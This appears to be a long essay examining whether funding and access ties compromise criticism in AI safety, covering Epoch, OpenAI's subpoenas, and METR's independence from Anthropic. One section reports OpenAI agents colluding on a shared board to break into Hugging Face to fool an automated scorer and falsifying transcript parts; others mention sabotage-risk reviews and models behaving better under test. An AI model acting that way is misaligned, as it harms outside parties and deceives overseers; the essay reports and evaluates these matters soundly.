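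Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they started work, and to disclose both publicly. It contacted the existing contributors individually and prepared 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see. These are improvements, but OpenAI would still own the 50 problems and had commissioned an even harder set. When readers asked about Epoch's next benchmark, an employee said his "best guess" was that Epoch would keep it entirely private, but that he was not making a public commitment.

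Epoch's contract with OpenAI delayed information that other critics needed to judge the o3 score and Epoch itself. There is no evidence that OpenAI's money led Epoch to withhold a criticism of OpenAI. The money may also have set part of Epoch's agenda. One reader suspected that Epoch would not have worked on the benchmark without it, but this is hard to judge because Epoch says only that the project required substantial resources.

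### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025 OpenAI was restructuring along more commercial lines. Elon Musk, one of its founders, was suing it for betraying its nonprofit mission, and OpenAI had countersued. In this litigation, OpenAI subpoenaed documents from nonprofits that had criticised the restructuring. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, reports that at least seven received subpoenas.

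Encode, an AI policy group with three full-time employees, had filed a brief in the case supporting some of Musk's arguments. It had also worked on SB 53, a California law that requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety information. In August a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Encode also received a separate subpoena.

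The Midas Project's only employee was its founder, Tyler Johnston. Two months earlier, the organization had helped publish "The OpenAI Files", a report on OpenAI's leadership and safety culture that drew on legal documents, press coverage and insiders' accounts, according to Nolan (2025). Johnston also received a subpoena at home.

Calvin waited to describe all this publicly until October, after the governor had signed SB 53. He told Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, that he had not wanted a fight between Encode and OpenAI to distract from the merits of the bill. By his own account, he held back a criticism of OpenAI for about two months for tactical reasons rather than out of fear. He accused the company of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

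Kwon replied that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation. He said Encode's support for Musk, and funding that it had not "fully disclosed", raised legitimate questions about whether it was working with OpenAI's competitors. Calvin said Musk did not fund Encode. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) discusses Kwon's remarks alongside those of David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, who had separately questioned the motives of AI safety campaigners. Advocates told Zeff that both men were trying to intimidate critics.

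Kwon's explanation is plausible, at least for some of the requests. Encode had chosen to take part in the lawsuit, and OpenAI would want to know whether Musk, who was suing it, was also paying its critics. Zvi's *OpenAI #15* quotes an earlier news report that OpenAI asked for documents on Musk's role in founding Encode and for any communications with him or Mark Zuckerberg, whom Musk had reportedly tried to recruit for a takeover bid. Calvin said no such documents existed.

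The broader requests are harder to justify this way. Calvin said OpenAI had also asked for all his private communications about SB 53. Johnston said it had demanded, in effect, a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public he had spoken to about the restructuring. He wrote that if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". Lawyers often ask for more than they need, so a broad request isn't proof of intimidation. But asking for a list of a critic's sources would frighten those sources, whatever OpenAI wanted it for.

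Encode refused to hand anything over, and Calvin said in October that OpenAI had not responded since. Neither group depended on OpenAI for money, so independent income doesn't protect a critic from every kind of pressure. Dealing with lawyers takes time that a group with one employee can't easily spare.

The subpoenas may still matter to groups that hope for OpenAI funding. The restructuring left the OpenAI Foundation with huge reserves, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that all but one of the foundation's board members also sit on the company's board. The Chronicle says the subpoenas are among the things that have unsettled other nonprofits and foundations.

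### Why company cases are easier to find

OpenAI was involved in three of these four episodes, and a foundation in only one. This is weak evidence that companies suppress more criticism than foundations do. OpenAI needed written terms to bind departing staff or to control when Epoch could name it, and a court demand has to be delivered to its recipient, so in each case someone had a document they could leak or post online. A foundation needs no contract to decline to renew a grant, and its staff don't have to give the applicant a reason.

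Suppose, for illustration, that companies and foundations each punish ten critics, and that half of the company cases become public but only one in twenty of the foundation cases. The public would hear of five company cases on average, and there would be about a 60% chance that it heard of no foundation cases. Reporters also pay far more attention to OpenAI than to a grantmaker that few of their readers have heard of.

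Publicity also seems to have made the harm easier to undo in the company cases. OpenAI dropped most of the departure agreements within days of the first Vox report, and Epoch changed its disclosure policy soon after the contractor's complaint. Good Ventures took much longer to reopen some of the areas it had left, and an applicant who is given no reason for a rejection may not know what to complain about.

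### Critics who kept their money

Critics who lost nothing are also easy to miss, because renewed grants rarely make news. Moskovitz wrote in June 2024 that a lot of Open Philanthropy's staff disagreed with him about the cuts and that, as far as he knew, nobody had lost a job over it. This is the donor's account rather than the staff's, and disagreeing inside an office is safer than publishing an attack. But it is evidence against the idea that the main donor's opinion determined who could work there.

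Habryka is a better test, because he criticised Good Ventures directly and under his own name. In the same discussion, he told Moskovitz that the combined giving of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures was "quite bad for the world". Moskovitz kept answering politely and said he was sorry that Open Philanthropy might have discouraged Habryka's efforts to bring in other funders. Two years later, Moskovitz was one of the first donors to Lightcone Commons. If that fund belongs to Habryka's organisation, as its name suggests, one of the harshest critics of Good Ventures came to handle some of its founder's money. Moskovitz had said he wanted more funders in the field, so his donation may not mean he had forgiven the criticism. It also doesn't restore the grants Lightcone lost.

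If OpenAI's account is right, its former employees kept their equity too. That includes Kokotajlo, who refused to sign the agreement and told the New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing", and the former staff who filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit in 2025, if they held any equity. The staff who filed the brief had more protection than a typical grantee, since OpenAI had promised in writing not to cancel what they had earned. Kokotajlo left before OpenAI made that promise, so he took a real risk.

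Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, had no such promise about his job when he responded publicly to Calvin's account of the subpoenas. According to Goldman, Achiam wrote that he might be endangering his career by speaking up, but that the affair "doesn't seem great". He thought Musk was out to get OpenAI, but wrote that the company must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

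SaferAI's cut to Anthropic's score and the hundreds of dissenting grantees Muehlhauser described also suggest that funders will sometimes pay people who disagree with them or with companies they have invested in. A worried grantee would most want to know how the funder treated later applications from those who had published their criticism, but this is not publicly known in either case.

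## The 2026 dispute over METR's independence from Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. As a first step, he proposed that they let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly an employee's access, and he named METR. The following Monday, the Substack author Kevin Bass posted a long attack on METR's independence and asked Congress to investigate. Protos reported in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* that the post had drawn nearly 5 million views, but said it had not checked whether Bass was right.

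Bass's main complaint was about money. Critics have also objected to METR's free use of company models, its personal ties with company staff, and its reliance on access that Anthropic can withdraw. METR could answer one of these objections well and another poorly.

### Following the money from Moskovitz

Bass argues that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, that these organizations support METR, and that METR then reviews Anthropic kindly. The argument fails if any of these claims is false.

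The first link is mostly sound. Moskovitz replied, "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit." Forbes had reported that he and Tuna moved a stake, which it estimated at no more than 0.8% of the company, into an unnamed nonprofit. Berger wrote that the shares did not literally go to Coefficient. Good Ventures Foundation's latest tax filing doesn't show where they went. Protos found that the filing lists hundreds of public stocks by name but groups private investments into generic categories, and Anthropic was still private.

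Moskovitz's link to METR is much weaker. METR's published donor list includes the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Britain's AI Security Institute and people from the trading firm Jane Street, but not Good Ventures or Coefficient. The payment that critics can document is from 2022, when Open Philanthropy gave about $1.5 million to the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit where METR began as a team called ARC Evals. METR became a separate organisation in December 2023.

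Moskovitz was already an Anthropic investor in 2022, when his money supported METR's parent, the Alignment Research Center. But that grant could not have come from shares he gave to a nonprofit in 2025. METR's *Updates* reported in August 2026 that the group had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. The whole 2022 grant is only about 2% of that, and the Alignment Research Center may have spent some of it on other work.

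The public record therefore does not support Bass's account of who funds METR today, but that record is incomplete. METR's donor list ends with "many others" and gives no amounts. METR (2026) wrote in a post on its confidentiality policy that it sorts information, including information about funding, into six levels of secrecy. An outsider therefore can't rule out a donor METR has not named.

Tallinn's connection to METR is easier to document than Moskovitz's. The Survival and Flourishing Fund appears on METR's list, so Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor, seems to help fund METR. The amount is probably modest. If METR received a tenth of the $30 million that the fund was expected to give AI safety groups in 2026, it would get $3 million, or about 4% of the new commitments, which it could replace.

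Pooled funds are harder to trace because they mix many people's gifts. METR's list includes pools run by Longview and by Effektiv Spenden, a German donation platform. It also includes the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation. The Audacious Project raised about $38 million for METR and RAND, a research institute, to jointly develop tests for dangerous AI capabilities. About $17 million of this was for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). Finding out how much of the pooled money came from Anthropic shareholders would require the pools' donor records and the donors' investment records.

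Protos's figure of $142 million in annualised commitments to METR is misleading. Protos doubled the $71 million committed over six months. Donors often commit money over several years, and METR may not raise as much in the next six months, so its annual income could be far lower.

Bass also claimed that the same money funds alarming coverage of AI through the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Coefficient's grants archive lists $3.7 million in direct awards to Tarbell. Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient supplied most of its funding as of 2025, but says that donors don't control its reporting. Coefficient's funding of Tarbell is not evidence that anyone pays METR.

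### METR's rules on donors

METR's rule on donations from AI company employees is stricter than it used to be. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote on the EA Forum (as elizabethbarnes) that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies. It excluded senior decision-makers and kept such gifts below half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation made by, or at the direction of, an employee of a frontier AI company. The rule is expensive because Anthropic's staff may soon be among the richest potential donors in the field.

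The one-line version of the rule on METR's website covers employees, but not former employees who kept their shares or outside investors such as Tallinn. An engineer with $50 million in Anthropic stock would have nearly the same financial interest in the company's reputation the day after she resigned as the day before. METR's full conflict of interest policy may cover a donor like her.

According to Protos, METR's conflict of interest policy states that the organization has never received payment for an assessment that identifies a company, and that it "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders". This goal sets no limit on any one donor's share. METR also promises to reduce conflicts where possible and to disclose any that remain in the reports they affect. Disclosure is useful to readers, but METR itself decides what counts as a conflict.

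### Free tokens

The complaint about free usage is correct. AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. METR's *Featured Research* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have given METR access and tokens, which it uses for "evaluations, research, and engineering". METR's engineers can therefore use free Claude tokens for work other than testing Anthropic's models. Barnes had earlier written that several companies gave METR free access for research even when it wasn't evaluating their models.

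METR discloses all this on the same page where it says it has accepted no funding from AI companies. Both statements are accurate if "funding" means cash, but a critic can reasonably reply that a gift that saves an organisation money has much the same effect as a donation. The page doesn't include a dollar value for the tokens, so readers can't tell how large the gift is.

METR's free usage probably creates little funding dependence, though, because METR could replace it. If the usage would cost, for example, $5 million a year at the normal price, METR could pay for it out of its new funding commitments, although it might hire fewer people. But METR could not buy access to unreleased models and internal records if a company refused to provide them.

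### Friends, advisers and shared offices

In an essay titled *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges objected to a shared office and to METR's personal ties to Anthropic. There is good evidence for at least one important tie: Holden Karnofsky, who used to advise METR without pay, is married to Anthropic's president. METR's disclosure, *Holden Karnofsky*, reports the marriage and says he is no longer affiliated with METR. It doesn't give the date he left, so readers can't tell from it whether he was still an adviser when METR first reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports, in October 2025.

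METR's founder, Barnes, wrote that she used to own equity in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, and would have sold it sooner if OpenAI had allowed more frequent sales. In September 2021, before METR became an independent organisation, she made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of the equity.

METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to company employees. These ties could soften a report without anyone noticing. Comparing how METR treats different companies is one way to check for this. In 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents, and later a METR employee and a Redwood employee did the same at OpenAI. METR reported new vulnerabilities at both companies. That is mildly reassuring, but METR staff may have friends at both, and nobody knows how many vulnerabilities someone without such ties would have found.

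On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received company computers, office space and access to internal tools. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on the same risks. Evaluators who sit near the engineers will hear about problems that never appear in documents. They will also make friends there, and may find it harder to write something that embarrasses those friends.

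The six evaluators embedded at Anthropic work separately from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team sees, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. This separation protects Anthropic's secrets and may shield the team from colleagues who want those projects to go smoothly. It also leaves fewer people at METR who can notice if the six have become too trusting.

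### Access that Anthropic can end

METR's dependence on companies for access is the most serious of these problems. Of the 22 risk assessments that METR lists on its website, 19 involved a partnership with a company. The three exceptions were evaluations of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone could download. METR can test such models without permission, but it needs Anthropic's cooperation to examine an unreleased Claude model or to learn how Anthropic monitors the agents it uses internally.

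*Who Funds the Watchdogs* argues that METR escaped dependence on one funder but became dependent on access that companies grant voluntarily. METR's own account supports this. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote that it relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected both the design of the exercise and smaller judgement calls. For example, companies could leave partway through without the public finding out, and METR had "a relatively high bar for what redactions we pushed back on".

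METR also left out some unflattering claims, which it said were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Any careful author drops weak and irrelevant claims, so this is not an admission that METR hid something important. The remark about redactions is more worrying, because METR says plainly that its need for good relations influenced how hard it pushed. This happened even though no company was paying METR a fee.

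Anthropic's October terms reduced the company's control over what METR can say. The company says it cannot veto METR's publications about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, but METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified. The six evaluators generally cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Clubic reports that Anthropic worries about leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. According to the report, Anthropic aims to share those details, after internal approval, when the stakes are high enough.

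Anthropic has a three-tier system for outside evaluators. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the bottom tier. It conducts narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. METR is the only organisation in the top tier.

The terms followed a struggle over what outside reviewers could publish. Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over this because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose what they could not see or publish.

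Anthropic says an evaluator needs expertise, independence, enough access and freedom to publish. It defines independence as owning no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. METR appears to meet the financial part of this test, apart from the tokens. It probably does not meet the operational part, because six of its staff work on Anthropic's computers in Anthropic's offices and could not do this job if the company asked them to leave.

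The right to publish is also less valuable if Anthropic can decline to invite METR back. Protos describes the September agreement as lasting eight weeks. An evaluator that hopes to extend its access has a reason to reserve its harshest criticism for findings that clearly justify a conflict. No public evidence shows that Anthropic has threatened to end METR's access, but METR has said that it makes allowances for the relationship even without a threat.

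### What METR has published since

METR published two reports about Anthropic on 5 November, while the company was preparing to go public. One reviewed what Anthropic's August risk report said about AI speeding up its own development. METR read the public report and a private version, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

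The other report estimated the acceleration itself. METR examined internal data and interviewed staff between 12 August and 29 October. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI use, again with great uncertainty. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times, which did not include the newest unreleased models.

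METR's staff do not seem to have started with this conclusion. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, who works there, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the report. She wrote that Anthropic already appeared to have crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration", based on her reading of the report and the policy. An evaluator determined to please Anthropic would probably not have let her say this in public.

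The headline estimate, that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, did not obviously hurt the company. It will alarm people who worry about AI but may delight prospective investors. The finding that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration is better evidence of METR's independence, because few companies want investors or regulators to hear that their official risk report was misleadingly mild.

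Anthropic's redactions make the estimate hard to check. METR said the company had removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

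That is a plausible reason to hide the causes of a speed-up. A company that wanted to protect its lead would also say it, and McCandlish gave both reasons himself. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement that METR's researchers had "complete independence to form their own conclusions". He added that this project was separate from the embedded evaluators' work and had begun well before it. The November reports are therefore a poor test of how Anthropic's October promises will work in practice.

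### How the rules for auditors compare

Like METR, financial auditors examine a company's private records and publish a judgement that outsiders use. The table compares the usual American rules for auditors of listed companies with METR's position at Anthropic.

| | Auditor of a listed company | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | The company pays the auditor | METR takes no fee, but uses free tokens |
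| Shares | The audit firm, its audit team and their immediate families may own none | Anthropic says evaluators should own none |
| Family ties | A close relative in a senior finance job at the company can disqualify an auditor | METR reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest |
| Need for a review | The law requires audited accounts | Anthropic volunteers |
| Dismissal | The company must announce it and disclose recent disagreements with the auditor | Anthropic has announced no equivalent duty |

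METR's present rules on pay are stricter than those for auditors. An accounting firm can earn millions of dollars a year from a client that is free to hire a rival, which METR's rules would forbid. Auditing rules also give little support to Bass's objection. They restrict an auditor's business dealings with a client's shareholders mainly when those shareholders have significant influence over the client, which accountants usually presume at about 20% of the votes. A donor with less than 1% would fall far below that level. Tallinn is harder to classify because of his reported role as an observer on Anthropic's board.

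If Anthropic dislikes METR's work, METR is in a much worse position than a listed company's auditor would be. The company can replace its auditor but must have one, and it has to tell investors about any recent disagreement with the old one over the accounts. Anthropic could end METR's access and say only that the agreement had expired. METR might object in public, but its staff would still have to honour their confidentiality agreements.

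No outside inspector has a right to read the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report. Financial auditors don't publish the invoices and emails they examine either, and investors mostly trust their conclusions. But auditors follow detailed public standards, government-backed inspectors can check their files, and investors can sometimes sue if the work was bad.

Anthropic compares its evaluators with the government examiners who work inside large banks, though it admits that the comparison is imperfect. Banks can't choose or dismiss their examiners, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, as Reuters notes. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that large banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff, while six people at Anthropic would use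 most of their capacity just keeping up with the documents. A team of six could therefore miss a great deal even if it were completely independent.

### The critics' interests

METR's critics have interests too. A Substack author gains readers from a post that millions of people see, and a security firm may hope to sell more evaluations. AI companies and investors who dislike outside oversight would benefit if the public stopped trusting the evaluators. Model Republic published an analysis of industry-linked groups in September 2026, during the dispute over METR.

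METR's donor list omits Coefficient, and Open Philanthropy gave $1.5 million to METR's parent in 2022. Readers can check both facts without knowing Bass's motives, and both would be true even if a company that opposes regulation had paid for his post. Nothing in the coverage suggests that one did. Such a motive would be a reason to suspect that he had left out facts favourable to METR, such as its refusal of donations from company employees, and to look for them.

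A speaker's interests matter more when readers have to take the speaker's word. If an anonymous critic claimed that METR had suppressed a finding to please Anthropic, readers could sensibly ask who the critic worked for. When METR presents an estimate whose best evidence Anthropic has removed, readers can just as sensibly ask what METR might lose by offending Anthropic.

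## What dependent researchers have published

METR's November reports embarrassed a company whose cooperation METR needs. Someone could accept this and still believe that dependence silences the field, because companies are only one possible target of criticism. Critics allege that researchers criticise AI companies freely, funders less, and the strategic assumptions they share with their funders least. The published record is a partial test of this claim.

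### METR on Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports five times since October 2025. The first review was mostly approving. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was very little risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. METR agreed, and Anthropic published METR's review with the report.

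Later reviews were more critical of the reasoning. In March, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to commit serious sabotage. It doubted that Anthropic's tests would catch a misaligned model, partly because a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. METR had also seen minor misbehaviour that the tests missed, which suggested they might have missed more. It called several supporting claims weak, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low.

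In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that the same model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model internally. METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse to show much, and it found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It still found the conclusion poorly supported after taking into account the changes Anthropic planned to make to the report.

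METR nonetheless agreed with the conclusion, as it had in March. Both times it relied partly on evidence from after the model's release. In March it noted that the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. In May it cited its own tests and the lack of reports that the model had automated a whole field. This is a sensible way to estimate risk, but a company doesn't have such evidence when it is deciding whether to release a model.

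In its October review, METR also questioned Anthropic's method but agreed that the risk was low, according to Zvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. A suspicious reader could take the repeated agreement as deference, but one would also expect it if the models really were low-risk and Anthropic had argued the case badly. METR's task was to judge the risk reports, so its reviews test how well Anthropic carries out its policy, not whether a safety-focused company should be building such models at all.

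### The attack on Hugging Face

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines how OpenAI's agents came to break into Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR. Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist and took part as a METR contractor.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had shared a message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many press accounts had instead described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to a test. Agents had also falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts examined.

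OpenAI decided what the investigators could look into. It chose the dates and excluded its own investigation and its plans for preventing another attack. The investigators could not run the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and it limited them to thirty quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, although their private report had contained more than 100. It paid no fee but supplied about $400,000 of free model use.

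The most damaging admissions about OpenAI's oversight therefore came from OpenAI. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes the company's own report, published the same day. OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened and conceded that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. It said it had since improved its monitoring and was strengthening the isolation of models under test. Outsiders might have found more if they had been allowed to investigate why the monitoring failed.

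Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected their judgement when drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions. Cotra was more dramatic in a personal essay on Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, whose subtitle calls the attack "a major warning shot" that may be the last. The difference might reflect restraint in the joint report, though people usually write more cautiously in technical reports than in essays.

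Many readers thought *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* was too limited. One LessWrong user said it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because OpenAI could redact it and refuse access next time. Another noted that the investigators had relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models to read the transcripts, although one of those models had taken part in the attack. In one case, the model reading the transcripts did not clearly identify an agent's behaviour as deceptive. Others were glad to have anything beyond OpenAI's own account.

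In July METR had published its view of what such investigations need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists METR's requirements as running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data. OpenAI provided over a thousand transcripts, let the investigators talk to staff, and invited them back twice when they reported gaps. This was substantial access, but well short of METR's list.

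### Reactions to the 2026 Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's old Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to stop training a model that reached a certain capability level unless it could be certain the model would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company dropped this pledge in February 2026. One executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

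GovAI, a research nonprofit that has received Open Philanthropy money, initially had a "rather negative" reaction to version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Its analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, noted that Anthropic had abandoned its commitment to pause and turned some protections into recommendations for the whole industry. It also noted that Anthropic had not weakened any existing protection, and would match a competitor's better ones if it could do so at similar cost.

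METR helped invent this kind of policy. Its president, Chris Painter, warned that danger could build up under the new version without crossing any clear threshold, according to AI Coachella Valley (2026), a secondhand summary that misspells METR's name.

Other critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky defended the change by pointing out that the policy had always allowed revisions, but he admitted that people could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". A critic replied in the comments that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy did bind them. Three months before the change, Mikhail Samin had published a post calling Anthropic untrustworthy, and one reader of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* thought Samin was now entitled to say "I told you so".

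These critics were testing whether Anthropic keeps its word, but the episode also bears on its core strategy, which is to try to start a "race to the top" in which other companies raise their standards to follow its example. Anthropic gave up a demanding commitment partly because its competitors had not made the same one. That counts somewhat against the strategy, although many developers adopted safety policies after Anthropic published its first.

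Amodei defended the strategy in October 2026, after Calvin, of the policy group Encode, published nine complaints about Anthropic. They included the new scaling policy, $500 billion in computing deals and a draft bill that would override parts of state AI laws. Amodei accepted Anthropic could have handled three of these better. He said much of what Calvin disliked followed from Anthropic's long-held strategy, and listed costly things it had done for safety, such as delaying the general release of its Mythos models and refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control. His list, which Zvi reproduces, is decent evidence that Anthropic will give up money for safety, but much weaker evidence that other companies behave better because Anthropic is racing them.

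### Criticism of the main funder

In 2023 an unnamed author on the EA Forum observed that the forum contained few specific criticisms of Open Philanthropy, and started a thread to collect some. The author did not say who employed or funded them. The post listed groups that had received substantial technical safety funding from Open Philanthropy in the previous two years. All were in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the author concluded that close connections with Open Philanthropy's staff seemed almost necessary to get funding.

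The list doesn't support that conclusion. One commenter pointed out that it covered only a Bay Area subset of the recipients, and posted publicly available figures for the grants of $1 million or more in 2021 and 2022. Another offered a more innocent explanation for the clustering, which was that people move to Berkeley because their colleagues are there, and those who have been around longest tend to run the research groups or make the grants. The same commenter thought that if Open Philanthropy refused grants whenever there was a possible conflict of interest, many of its grantmakers could no longer date anyone in their social circles. The thread is better evidence that such ties were common than that they helped anyone get a grant.

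In 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an American advocacy group, published a more thorough critique. He used LinkedIn and official biographies to look up AI safety grantmakers at five funders, including Open Philanthropy, Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He found six people who had worked for philanthropies or nonprofits outside effective altruism, and none who seemed to have made grants there. He also complained that the funders judged most AI governance applications without written criteria. In his previous job he had spent five years refereeing grants for homelessness services, using published scoring rules.

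The census may miss jobs that people leave off their public profiles, and it doesn't establish that conventional experience leads to better grants. A foundation that funds homelessness work can count how many people found housing, but nobody yet knows which AI governance papers will matter. The census still suggests that the field's grantmakers learned their work in similar places, which could contribute to a selection effect.

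His wider series criticized the funders' strategy as well as their procedures. He estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and thought this was backwards because good ideas achieve nothing without political support. He sent the five funders the grantmaking critique a week before publication, and several people suggested corrections. CAIP, the advocacy group he led, was running out of money, so he had less to lose by criticizing funders than someone awaiting a renewal. CAIP also stood to benefit if funders took his advice.

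Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, had more to lose, yet it published an article on the field's insularity. The article describes the "tight circle" of donors behind many training programmes, notes that the founder of METR's parent organisation is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient, and warns that the field may mistake groupthink for truth. It also acknowledges that people generally manage these ties in good faith.

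### Critics of shared assumptions

Some researchers reject the whole plan of building powerful AI and making it safe along the way. They include Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who expects superintelligence to kill everyone. His views did not stop Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, from giving MIRI millions of dollars up to 2020. MIRI has since relied mainly on other donors. His views may have made Open Philanthropy's funding harder to keep, but the grants alone are not enough evidence to tell.

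Carlsmith was moving from Coefficient to Anthropic when he concluded that nobody has an adequate plan. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has criticised mechanistic interpretability, a popular research agenda that tries to understand what a model is computing by studying its internal parts. According to Transformer, he called the surge of interest in this work "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". His centre had itself relied heavily on Open Philanthropy's money.

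People with public funding have questioned the field's evidence too. Transformer quotes a paper on "scheming", meaning an AI system secretly pursuing its own aims. Its authors, several of them at Britain's government-funded AI Security Institute, warned that a small, close-knit group was writing most of the papers on the subject and might over-interpret what it saw. They compared this work with attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language, when researchers read too much into the animals' behaviour. They still took the risk of scheming seriously and wanted better experiments.

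### Eleven criticisms compared

The table compares eleven public criticisms from 2023 to 2026. The selection covers companies, funders and shared assumptions, and favours authors whose income is at least partly known. The selection is illustrative, so the number of rows for each target doesn't indicate how often people criticise it. "Execution" means how well an organisation carries out its plan, and "core" means whether the plan is right.

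| Critic | Source of income | Target | Execution or core strategy | What the target did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, two reviews, 2026 | Donations; free tokens from companies | Anthropic | Execution | Planned revisions to both reports |
| Wijk and colleagues, 2026 | METR's and Redwood's donors; free model use from OpenAI | OpenAI | Execution | Redacted some details; gave more access; improved monitoring |
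| GovAI, 2026 | Grants, including past Open Philanthropy money | Anthropic | Execution | Kept the new policy |
| Calvin, 2026 | Encode, a nonprofit | Anthropic | Mostly execution | Amodei replied and conceded some mistakes |
| Unnamed forum author, 2023 | Undisclosed | Open Philanthropy | Execution | No known change |
| Habryka, 2024 | Lightcone, which had lost access to Good Ventures grants | Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy | Core | Moskovitz replied, and later gave to Lightcone Commons |
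| Head of CAIP, 2025 | CAIP, which was running out of money | Five funders | Both | Several people sent corrections |
| Transformer, 2025 | Mainly Coefficient | Funders and the field | Mostly execution | Coefficient was still its primary funder in 2026 |
| Carlsmith, 2025 | Coefficient, then Anthropic | All developers' plans | Core | Anthropic had already hired him |
| Hendrycks, 2025 | Center for AI Safety, with past Open Philanthropy money | Interpretability research and its backers | Core | No known reply |
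| Yudkowsky, 2025 | MIRI, now mainly other donors | The whole approach | Core | Companies kept building |

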